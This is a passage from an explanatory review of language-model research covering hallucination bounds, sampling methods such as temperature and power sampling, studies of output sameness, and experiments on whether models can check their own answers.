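Here V is the number of valid outputs. The last term, δ, compares the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold with the share of real text they make up.

The inequality follows from counting the classifier's two kinds of mistake.

- Suppose it wrongly accepts a fraction f of the errors. The model gives each of them a probability above 1/E, so it produces one of them with probability at least f.
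- Suppose it wrongly rejects a fraction g of real text. Apart from δ, the model also puts a fraction g of its own probability on texts below the threshold. The valid texts among these can take up at most V/E, since there are at most V of them and each has probability at most 1/E. The rest goes to errors.

The model's error rate is at least f + g − V/E − δ, where f + g is twice the misclassification rate because each kind of text makes up half the test.

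In an extreme case, the model knows nothing about a person's birthday and assigns each date a probability of 1/365. With 364 wrong dates, the threshold is 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half the test. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent, almost exactly the model's true error rate of 364/365.

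There is reason to expect δ to be small after pretraining. If the model put too much or too little total probability above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down or up would improve its training score. A fully trained model should have no such easy improvement left. Researchers call a model calibrated when its probabilities match real frequencies, and a small δ is a weak form of calibration.

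The inequality also implies that a calibrated base model that rarely errs must be a good classifier of validity. This is some evidence against the idea that imitation leaves a model with no means of evaluation. But the test uses random errors, which may be nothing like the model's own. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to one wrong date and 0.1 to the right one. The classifier accepts both. A randomly chosen wrong date is that one only once in 364 times, so the classifier is right on more than 99.8 percent of the test. Yet 90 percent of the model's own answers are wrong, and the classifier accepts them all.

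### Facts that appear once

The classifier can make mistakes on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and Kalai and colleagues estimate how often these facts cause errors. Suppose a corpus mentions birthdays ten times, with five mentions of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each of two people whose birthdays appear only in their obituaries. Alan Turing devised a method that uses the share of mentions concerning a birthday that appears once, here 20 percent, to estimate the chance that the next mention would be of someone new. A model that reproduces the distribution of birthday statements will therefore make about 20 percent of its statements about people whose birthdays it hasn't seen, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

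The precise result covers facts chosen at random, each with one correct answer. With probability at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of the training examples that concern a fact appearing only once, N is the number of training examples, and E is now the number of wrong answers per question. With s at 20 percent, N at 100 million and 364 wrong dates, the bound is 18 percent minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also proved that some calibrated program does no worse than about 20 percent, so the estimate is close to the best possible. For small samples the correction is too large for the bound to be useful.

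Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without prompts or "I don't know" answers. They stress that the argument doesn't apply to facts that follow a rule, such as 572 being less than 120,523, because a model can learn the rule. It also doesn't apply to facts that appear many times. They think most published articles are in this group, so invented references need another explanation.

A model can fail even on facts that follow a rule if it is too simple to represent the rule. Kalai and colleagues consider a model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model can't distinguish them, and if they are equally common it is wrong at least half the time.

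In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the link between hallucination and facts that appear only once in the training data. They used 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year to train simple models that predict each item from the one before it. By changing how often records repeated, they varied the share that appeared only once from 0 to 100 percent. As that share grew, the rate of false records the models generated rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50 percent. The rate stayed below the share of records seen once, which the theory allows because the models also became less well calibrated.

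Miao and Kearns then made calibration worse on purpose. For a small neural network trained on invented biographies, they repeated 5 percent of the training examples ten times near the end of training, and false statements fell by about 40 percent. They think the repetition concentrated the model's probability on facts it had learned well, so it stated facts it was unsure of less often. The effect varied with the type of network. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10 percent. Where repetition helped, the model made fewer errors by saying fewer uncertain things, much as the integer learner does, and there is no sign that it became better at recognising errors.

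Kalai and colleagues point out that a language model would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. It would be badly calibrated as a model of text, which is why likelihood training doesn't produce it.

### How real training text differs

The difficulty comes from the list of candidates, so it remains even when, as with real training text, no opponent arranges the examples to mislead the learner. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that generation with breadth is still impossible on the same lists when the examples are drawn at random, and Karbasi and colleagues say their detection result carries over too. In the number game, removing "all numbers" from the list would make detection possible. A network's design and earlier training may rule out candidates in a similar way, which could help it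 recognise errors as much as labels do, provided the candidates it rules out really are false. Nobody knows which candidates a real corpus leaves open.

Success or failure "in the limit" may also differ from performance in practice. A program that succeeds in the limit may take longer to do so than any real training run. A detector counts as failing if it never stops making mistakes, even if they become ever rarer. It might err at steps 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000, and less and less often after that, and most users would still consider it very successful.

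The detection theorem also does not cover prompts, because its model has only a set of possible outputs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extended their generation theorem to prompts, and Kalai and colleagues proved a version of their bound that includes prompts. Karbasi and colleagues expect their detection theorem to extend as well, but leave the proof to future work.

The most important assumption here is that all the examples are correct and none of them identifies an error. Real text violates this assumption because it contains unmarked falsehoods. If the truth is "1 to 7" and the examples mistakenly include an 8, a learner that trusts them will permanently rule out the truth.

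Real text also contains many true statements about what is false. "The Sydney Harbour Bridge did not open in 1923" is a correct example, but it gives a model the same information as "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923" labelled as an error. The number game can include such statements if, for each number n, the truth contains either "n is in the set" or "n is not in the set". If the set is "1 to 7", the opponent must eventually reveal "8 is not in the set", which can't be true if the set is "all numbers". No candidate now lies inside another, so Angluin's condition holds and a detector can win from correct examples alone.

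For language, then, the line between correct examples and labelled errors is less sharp than the theorems suggest. But the game guarantees that every false item is eventually denied, and real text doesn't. Nobody has published denials of all 364 wrong birthdays for a person mentioned in a single obituary, or of every wrong step that a model might write in a new proof.

Karbasi and colleagues see their theorem as support for training on human feedback, which gives models information about errors that pretraining text lacks. In the theorem, though, the labels are always correct and eventually cover everything. Human raters make mistakes and see only a small sample of a model's outputs, so researchers have to measure how much their feedback helps.

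## How does sampling shape the output, and is a more probable output a better one?

Sampling draws text from a language model's next-token probabilities. It does not change the model's weights, but it strongly affects whether the model writes careful answers, lively stories or nonsense. Most sampling methods favour outputs that already have a high probability, in effect using probability as a measure of quality. How well these methods work is therefore evidence about whether a model's own probabilities can be used to judge its outputs.

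### Temperature

The simplest control is temperature, written T. Before each draw, the program raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

P_T(token) = P(token)^(1/T) / (sum of P^(1/T) over all tokens)

Suppose a model has to continue "For dinner we had" and only four words are possible.

| Temperature | pasta | soup | fish | gravel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
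| 1/2 | 68.1% | 24.5% | 7.0% | 0.4% |
| 1 (unchanged) | 50% | 30% | 16% | 4% |
| 2 | 38.1% | 29.5% | 21.6% | 10.8% |

A temperature below 1 makes likely words even more likely. As T approaches zero, the program always writes "pasta", which is called greedy decoding. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, so "fish" becomes more likely, but the probability of "gravel" rises by a much larger factor. The formula uses only the probabilities, so it can't make the unusual but sensible word more likely without also doing so for the absurd one.

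### Cutting off unlikely tokens

A real vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, and most of them make no sense at any given point. Each of these senseless tokens has a tiny probability, but if together they add up to 1 percent at every step, a text of 200 tokens has only a 13 percent chance of avoiding them all. Many programs therefore discard unlikely tokens before drawing the next one, usually by one of three rules.

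- Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, such as 50.
- Top-p adds up the most probable tokens until their total reaches p, often 0.9, and discards the rest.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction, often a tenth, of the highest one.

Suppose one token has a probability of 0.85 and thirty others have 0.005 each. Top-p at 0.9 keeps the leading token and ten of the others, although those ten are no more probable than the twenty it drops. Min-p at 0.1 keeps only the leading token. Now suppose fifty names for a character in a story have a probability of 0.02 each. Top-p drops five good names, while min-p keeps all fifty.

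These rules work best if sensible tokens rank above senseless ones. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the ranking at single steps in open-ended writing. They completed the text from each candidate token and had a model judge whether the result made sense. Good and bad tokens were mixed together far down the ranking, so a looser cut-off let in both. They also used these judgements to build an ideal filter, which dropped exactly the tokens that led to bad text. Using it for only the first two tokens gave a variety score of 0.40, compared with 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p, and 0.25 for both top-p and no cut-off, though scores differed a lot between prompts.

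Sampling can go wrong even when the model ranks the valid tokens first. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for a random US state, the valid tokens ranked first, but the standard sampling rules failed to find where they ended. A rule given only the number of valid tokens at each step could produce every state equally often and nothing else.

Their theory suggests that variety disappears quickly when temperature is the only control and nearly every output has to be valid. It assumes that valid tokens rank first and that probability falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next. Under these assumptions, each point with more than one good continuation at least halves the share of valid outputs that the model effectively covers. After ten such points, that share is less than a thousandth.

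### Guidance in image generators

Image generators have a control of their own, called guidance. Ho and Salimans introduced the usual form in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). At each step of removing noise, the network makes one prediction with the user's caption and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without caption + w × (prediction with caption − prediction without caption)

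When w = 1, this is the prediction with the caption. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, set w to 7.5 by default. Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance made the pictures easier to recognise but less varied, and that very strong guidance produced garish colours.

Guidance and low temperature both trade variety for quality, but they use probability differently. Low temperature favours outputs that are already probable, while guidance compares the model's own estimates with and without the caption and favours what the caption makes more probable. A plain grey background may be probable whatever the caption says, so guidance does not favour it. This comparison comes closer to measuring whether a picture suits its caption than the picture's probability alone does.

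### How alike are the outputs?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models repeat themselves and one another. They sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, with T = 1 and top-p at 0.9. To score the similarity of any two responses, they used a separate program to turn each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A score of 1 meant the same meaning. The average similarity among one model's responses to a request was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models wrote the same one: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

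Changing the sampling helped little. With min-p and a temperature of 2, 61 percent of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers lack a proper comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for responses to unrelated requests, which are between 0.1 and 0.2, and call this only a reference for the scale. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a language and often a format, so Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to one request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of these pairs were above 0.8. The original responses passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

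The best-known example in the dispute is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled what each response in the original data compared time to, they found that 90 percent used a river and 3 percent used weaving, while the rest used a variety of other images. The river's dominance might mean that the models have collapsed, or that they imitate people accurately, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Only a sample of human answers could show which is right. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online, but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

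They also question whether we can learn anything about sampling in general from the min-p test. Min-p's inventors reported that it made text more creative, but a reanalysis of their human ratings found no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality or variety.

### Where variety goes

Much of the sameness arises after pretraining. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78 percent of cases. When they ruled out 42, it answered 37 about half the time. Raising the temperature couldn't fix this. On some of their tasks, the leading token was more than a million times as probable as the next. Turning that into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the provider allows at most 2.

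Jang and colleagues then followed one open model, OLMo 2, through its training. At each stage they asked it to draw answers in stated proportions and measured the error on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. The base model scored 0.24. The error rose to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on human preferences and 0.44 after training on verifiable rewards. Further pretraining on code barely changed another model's error, so extra training alone wasn't the cause.

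*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises another experiment, in which training on example answers preserved variety and preference training removed it. After preference training, all the model's answers meant the same thing for 40 to 79 percent of questions in a test about common misconceptions. That may be no loss for a factual question, so the two experiments probably measure different kinds of variety. Example answers can still affect what a model writes. The same paper reports that researchers traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and men called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

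Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer an explanation for the effect of preference training. They suppose that raters like familiar text a little more than it deserves, so that the reward contains a bonus for text that the base model finds probable:

reward(x) = quality(x) + b × log P_base(x)

Reward training usually includes a penalty, of strength c, for moving away from the base model. The best possible result of such training then satisfies

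P_trained(x) ∝ P_base(x)^(1 + b/c) × e^(quality(x)/c)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Among outputs of equal quality, training raises the base probability to a power above 1. If b equals c, the power is 2, and a joke that was ten times as probable as another becomes a hundred times as probable, although it is no funnier.

To check whether raters give probable text a bonus, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. The response with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness score. They call this a bias, but probable text might also often be clearer and better organised, in which case the raters were rewarding quality. The correctness ratings can't distinguish between the two explanations.

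### Getting variety back

If a model favours different outputs for different requests, changing the request can restore some variety. Zhang and colleagues asked the model for five jokes with a probability for each, instead of one joke. In creative writing, this method made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. When they asked for US states this way, the stated probabilities were close to each state's frequency in a large collection of pretraining text.

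Asking for probabilities may matter less than asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this method with just asking for all the answers to a question. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8 percent of the possibilities, and the version with probabilities covered 87.2 percent. For a small Llama model, asking for probabilities raised coverage by about one percentage point.

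Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied metaphors by rewording the request, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea's share of the responses they could classify fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. However, the number of distinct ideas didn't rise by a statistically reliable amount, and they didn't check the quality of the metaphors.

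Other methods change more than the wording of the request. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reports that putting some of the network's original pretrained layers back into the finished model made its answers to open questions more varied while keeping them mostly correct. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers had models think in different languages. *Sample What You Say* (2026) points out that more varied output can still have the wrong distribution, since someone who asks for a 70/30 split doesn't want 50/50.

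The alternatives evidently survive the later training, and a suitable prompt can bring them out. Jang and colleagues found something similar with public opinion. When GPT-4o played many different survey respondents one at a time, its pooled answers differed from real survey results by 0.46, on the same scale as before. When it described the spread of answers in a single reply, the error was 0.22, so its description was better evidence of what it had learned than the frequency of its answers.

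### The most probable text and images

The most probable output can be terrible. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) computed the single most probable output of a translation system exactly, which normally takes too much computation. For more than half of the sentences, that output was an empty translation. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2020) searched for highly probable continuations with the language model GPT-2 and got dull text that soon repeated the same phrases endlessly. Human writing was less probable, with surprising words scattered throughout. The paper also introduced top-p sampling.

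Coin tosses illustrate part of the reason a more probable output isn't always better. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. In practice that sequence will never occur. Each sequence with about 60 heads is less probable, but there are so many of them that nearly every real sequence is of that kind. Ordinary good writing similarly mixes more and less predictable words, so a text made entirely of the most predictable words is unlike anything in the corpus, even if the model has learned the corpus perfectly.

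Likelihood also proved unreliable for detecting unfamiliar images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained image models on photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave photographs of house numbers higher likelihood than pictures of the kind they were trained on. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2020) linked the effect to simplicity. Smooth, plain images get high likelihood almost regardless of the training data, just as they compress into small files.

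Diffusion models have the same weakness. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025) built a sampler that steers toward images of very high probability density. It produced cartoon-like drawings and blurry images, even from models whose training data contained no such images. Ordinary sampling almost never reaches these regions because they occupy so little volume that their total probability is negligible.

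These failures don't rule out a moderate preference for probable outputs. They come from searching for the most probable output or from comparing the probabilities of very different things, such as images of house numbers and animals.

### Raising whole outputs to a power

Low temperature sharpens each token separately. The power distribution sharpens whole outputs instead. It raises the probability of each complete output to a power α above 1 and rescales:

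P_power(x) = P(x)^α / (sum of P^α over all possible outputs)

In the formula from Zhang and colleagues, the base probability appears in this form. Power sampling aims for the same sharpening without any training.

Low temperature and the power distribution can give very different results. Suppose an answer starts with token A (probability 0.6) or token B (0.4). A has two possible endings, each with probability 0.5, and B has only one.

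| Output | Original probability | Power 4, whole output | Temperature 1/4, token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first ending | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 19.4% | 41.8% |
| A, second ending | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 19.4% | 41.8% |
| B | 0.4 | 61.2% | 16.5% |

For the power distribution, 0.3⁴ is 0.0081 and 0.4⁴ is 0.0256, so the B output gets 0.0256 / (0.0081 + 0.0081 + 0.0256), or 61 percent. At temperature 1/4, the weights for the first token are 0.6⁴ = 0.1296 for A and 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 for B, so B gets only 16.5 percent, because the program chooses the first token before the split between A's two endings affects the draw.

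Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) show in *Scalable Power Sampling* that low-temperature sampling and power sampling differ by one factor per token. To get the power distribution from low temperature, one multiplies each token's sharpened probability by the sum of the sharpened probabilities of all its possible continuations. This factor is 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁴ = 0.125 for A and 1 for B, which gives 0.1296 × 0.125 = 0.0162 for A and 0.0256 for B, as before. The factor lowers the chance of a token that leads to many mediocre continuations, which is useful in a proof where an easy-looking first step leads to no clear next step.

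But the power distribution compares texts rather than answers. If A's two endings were two ways of writing the same number, that number would have a 60 percent chance of being the model's answer. Power sampling would still count the two wordings separately and usually choose B. Counting how many samples agree on each answer avoids this.

### Can power sampling replace reward training?

Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly, because the sum in the formula runs over every possible text. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) approximates it with a method from statistical physics.

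1. The program writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. It picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it.
3. It compares the probabilities of the old and new versions, raised to the power 4 and corrected for how easily the program proposes each one. The new version replaces the old one if it comes out ahead, and sometimes even if it doesn't.
4. After ten such attempts, it moves on to the next block.

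They estimated that this takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The method uses no checker, reward or further training, so the model's own probability is the only basis for judging outputs.

They compared it with GRPO, a common method of reward training, using verifiable rewards for mathematical problems. The tests were MATH500 (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options). These are the percentages of correct answers for one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

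| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature (1/4) | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling (power 4) | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reward training (GRPO) | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling came close to reward training in mathematics and science and beat it at programming, which the reward training hadn't covered. Its answers also stayed varied. Karan and Du measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. When k was large, power sampling did as well as the base model, while the reward-trained model fell behind.

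The table also shows that low temperature alone accounts for most of the gain. On MATH500 it added 19 points, and power sampling added about 6 more. Some of the comparisons with reward training are weak. A third model, Phi-3.5-mini, solved 73 percent of the programming problems with power sampling and 13 percent after GRPO training. But it solved 21 percent before that training, so GRPO had made it worse.

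Two papers from October 2026 give less favourable results. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue that practical samplers never get close to the power distribution. With a power of 4, Karan and Du's method mostly accepts rewrites that are more probable and rejects the rest, so it moves toward more probable text and then gets stuck. A newer sampler, which develops many partial texts in parallel, ends up with a few near-copies.

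Talwar and colleagues then tried a much simpler method, best-of-N, which samples several answers at low temperature and keeps the one with the highest average probability per token. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.1 percent with low-temperature sampling, 67.2 percent with best-of-N and 70.6 percent with the parallel sampler. A variant of best-of-N that picked the most probable partial texts every 64 tokens scored 70.0 percent.

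They also trained models to match the power distribution directly, and these models came much closer to it than the samplers had. This worked best for only one model, though it should have done so generally if the gains came from the distribution itself. That model, an instruction-trained Qwen, scored 78.4 percent on MATH500 and 41.0 percent on GPQA, compared with 75.4 and 35.1 percent at low temperature. Phi-3.5-mini did worse in mathematics than it had with the parallel sampler, and the base version of Qwen collapsed into answers that were far too short.

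The collapse happens because long texts have low probability. A good answer of 20 tokens at 0.9 each has a total probability of 0.12, while a useless reply of five tokens at 0.8 each has a total of 0.33. The useless reply is 2.7 times as probable, and raising both probabilities to the power of 4 makes it 53 times as probable. The samplers in use avoid this only because they don't reach their target distribution. Averaging per token also removes the problem, which may be why best-of-N scored 67.2 percent with the average and 62.6 percent with the total.

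The criticism concerns the power distribution more than the use of probability as a judge, since best-of-N also picks answers by their probability. A better sampler can still beat best-of-N. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) describes a sampler that rewrites the text from places where the model's uncertainty suddenly rises, such as the choice between two proof strategies, instead of from random places. In tests on two models and three benchmarks with the same token budget, it beat best-of-N with ordinary samples in all six comparisons, and best-of-N with low-temperature samples in five of six.

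The other October paper, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), tests Karan and Du's power sampling on three base models, with stronger baselines and harder problems. On the same MATH-500 problems, power sampling scored 2.35 to 3.50 points higher than ordinary sampling, but still 9.6 to 10.9 points lower than reward training. These gains are smaller than Karan and Du's partly because the ordinary sampling here already used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p cut-off, which captured much of the benefit.

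Power sampling is meant to improve reasoning, but it brought no consistent gain on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. The larger Qwen model scored 16.7 percent on the 2024 problems with power sampling and 20.0 percent without it. The share of long answers that ended in repetition also rose from 6.7 to 13.1 percent, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 percent. Holtzman and colleagues had seen the same repetitive loops in GPT-2.

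### When a model's own probability is a usable judge

Sharpening helps when the correct answer is already the most probable one. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. Raising these to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 100 percent gives about 87, 11 and 2 percent. If the first answer is correct, sharpening raises the chance of a correct reply from 50 to 87 percent. If the second is correct, the chance falls from 30 to 11 percent. The average gain on a test therefore depends on how often the model ranks the right answer first.

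The results fit this account. In the study by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, sharpening helped the smaller Qwen model on MATH-500, where it already got 71 percent right with ordinary sampling, but not on AIME, where it got about 10 percent right. Sharpening also did not widen the range of MATH-500 problems the model could solve. In eight attempts per problem, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 at least once and ordinary sampling solved 408. Power sampling solved only two problems that ordinary sampling missed, while ordinary sampling solved ten that power sampling missed.

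Probability is thus a reasonable way to choose among several answers to the same question if the model is already fairly good at such questions, and if the answers have similar lengths or the score is an average per token. It also takes almost no extra computation, since the program has already computed the probabilities. A mild power is safer than a strong one. Talwar and colleagues found that training toward a power of 1.5 slightly raised the chance of at least one correct answer in many attempts, while stronger powers lowered it.

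Probability is a poor measure of quality when comparing answers to different questions or different kinds of output, because short, plain and familiar wording all raise it. It also becomes harder to interpret after reward training. When asked for a random number, GPT-4o has a strong tendency to answer 42, but that doesn't make 42 a better random number than 58.

Probability fails most clearly as a guide to quality when a request has many good answers. The most probable answer is then the most common one, and favoring it removes variety that the user may have wanted. A separate score doesn't necessarily help. Jiang and colleagues collected ratings from 25 people for each response and compared them with scores from language models, reward models and model judges. The scores matched human ratings less well on responses that divided the raters, even though those responses were about as good overall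 as the others.

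## Can a model tell which of its own answers are right?

Choosing the most probable answer works only when the model already ranks the right answer first, and its probabilities don't show when it does. A more direct test is to show the model an answer and ask whether the answer is right. The results depend heavily on who wrote the answer.

### Asking for a verdict

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran the test that much later work follows. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, answered questions in trivia, arithmetic, programming and other subjects. They then showed the model each of its answers and computed P(True), the probability it assigned to the verdict "True". P(True) tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and it separated the two better in larger models.

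Almost all of these were base models, so likelihood training alone had given them some way to evaluate their answers at runtime, which Sutton's argument rules out. They needed help with the format, so the researchers put up to 20 examples of graded answers into the prompt. Without examples, P(True) matched the models' real accuracy less well.

Kadavath and colleagues also noticed that models rated their own answers as more plausible, which made those answers harder to judge. A simpler explanation than self-recognition is that the weights that made an answer probable also make it look plausible afterwards. The models can't have been recognising their own work, because the prompt didn't show who had written an answer. Judgment improved when the prompt included several of the model's other answers to the same question, perhaps because the model could then compare them.

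AUROC measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Yeom, Sok and colleagues measured P(True) for ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (October 2026). The average AUROC was 0.82 on trivia, 0.80 on questions about particular cultures, and 0.69 on multiple-choice exam questions.

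The probabilities were much less reliable than the ranking, differing from the models' real accuracy by 27 to 37 percentage points on average. They also varied with the language of the instruction. One correct French answer got a P(True) of 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French, and below 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi. Yeom and colleagues read the probability of the first word, so the models could not reason before judging.

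Asking a model for a verdict on its answer doesn't always add much to the probability it originally gave that answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared the two as measures of confidence on a multiple-choice science test, using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 50 percent would score 0.25. Asking for a verdict improved the score from 0.27 to 0.20 for Phi-2 and from 0.27 to 0.24 for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, but made it slightly worse for a smaller Qwen model. For a DeepSeek model, it improved the score from 0.43 to 0.37, which is still worse than a constant 50 percent.

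### Checking an answer that someone else proposes

Models seem much better at judging answers that aren't their own. In the invented-facts experiment by Davidson and colleagues, models learned to check a fact before they could state it, which researchers call the generation-verification gap. The gap appeared in all four model families (Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama), at two sizes each, on 150 facts in six subjects with ten training sentences for each. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to state the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to check them declined slowly and then levelled off.

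Next, they rewrote every training sentence about a fact to give a new answer and continued training. The models soon produced only the new answer but accepted both the new and old answers as correct. No training sentence had denied the old answer, so the models were like a learner that sees only correct examples.

Davidson and colleagues looked for similar patterns in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, flagship commercial models from OpenAI and Google. They couldn't control what these models had trained on, so they chose records that people write about to different extents: closing share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither state nor check the answers for obscure records, could check but not state them for somewhat better-known ones, and could do both for well-known ones.

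For basketball games played around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score about half the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80 percent of the correct ones and rejected 88 percent of the false ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about such a game, Alice is right, and each asks the model to check their own score. The model accepts only Alice's score about 70 percent of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only Bob's 2.4 percent of the time (0.20 × 0.12). Otherwise it accepts both or neither.

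More reasoning before answering didn't close the gap, and it made the OpenAI models more willing to accept both right and wrong statements. The models also showed a mild form of the confusion between old and new answers. For example, they were less likely to reject a wrong song as that week's number three if it had held that position a week earlier or later than if it was another song from the top ten.

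The wrong answers in all these tests came from the researchers. A model's own wrong answer is harder for it to reject, because the model gave that answer the highest probability.

### Checking its own answers

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested Google's open model Gemma 3 27B on its own wrong answers and on wrong answers it had not written. The model answered 7,227 trivia questions and got 75.5 percent right. When shown its answers again, it confirmed 98 percent of the right ones but also 68 percent of the wrong ones. They then gave it wrong answers from elsewhere and measured how well it told right from wrong using d′, a statistic that is zero for a judge who can't tell at all. The model's d′ was 1.67 for its own answers, 2.57 when the wrong answers were plausible ones from elsewhere, and 5.08 when they had nothing to do with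 the question.

Older models were also much worse at picking the right answer when the wrong ones were plausible. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 pick the correct summary of a news article from several candidates. It was right every time when the other summaries were about something else, but only 19 percent of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. In ten of 13 language tasks, at least one of the two models tested, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, wrote better answers than people did but was worse than they were at recognising the right one. In another test, GPT-4 wrote a story about people who spend years sketching designs for a house, then said that the story mentions only one design.

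Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested whether models can pick the best of their own answers. They sampled several answers to each question and compared the accuracy of the one the model chose as best with that of one picked at random. In 54 of 56 experiments on word problems, trivia, common misconceptions and following instructions, the model's choice was not reliably better than random. Choosing raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy on word problems from 77.7 to 78.8 percent, but lowered the smallest Llama 2 model's accuracy on trivia from 37.1 to 20.2 percent.

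They interpret this as evidence that models aren't reliably better at judging than at producing. That is fair for the models they used, but the test was hard to pass. When all the sampled answers are the same, choosing between them can't help, and a small real gain could easily fall short of statistical significance. The results also don't contradict those of Davidson and colleagues, because a model may be good at rejecting a basketball score that a researcher made up and still be bad at choosing between two answers that it judges equally plausible.

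### Medical images and the verification mirage

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, measured this leniency toward a model's own errors in six vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text. All six were small open models, mostly with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and some were specialised for medicine. The models answered questions about medical images from five datasets, such as which organ a scan shows or which side of the body has a lesion. In a new conversation, each model then saw the image, the question and its own answer, and judged whether the answer was correct.

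On average, the models accepted 71.0 percent of their wrong answers. Their verdicts were wrong 48.5 percent of the time. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the model was more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

To test whether this was just because the models accept nearly everything, Jin and colleagues had every model judge all 20,394 wrong answers from all six, without indicating who had written them. They used a statistical model to allow for some checkers being more lenient and some models' errors being more convincing. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the checker had written it. For a model that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers, this would mean accepting about 70 to 90 percent of its own.

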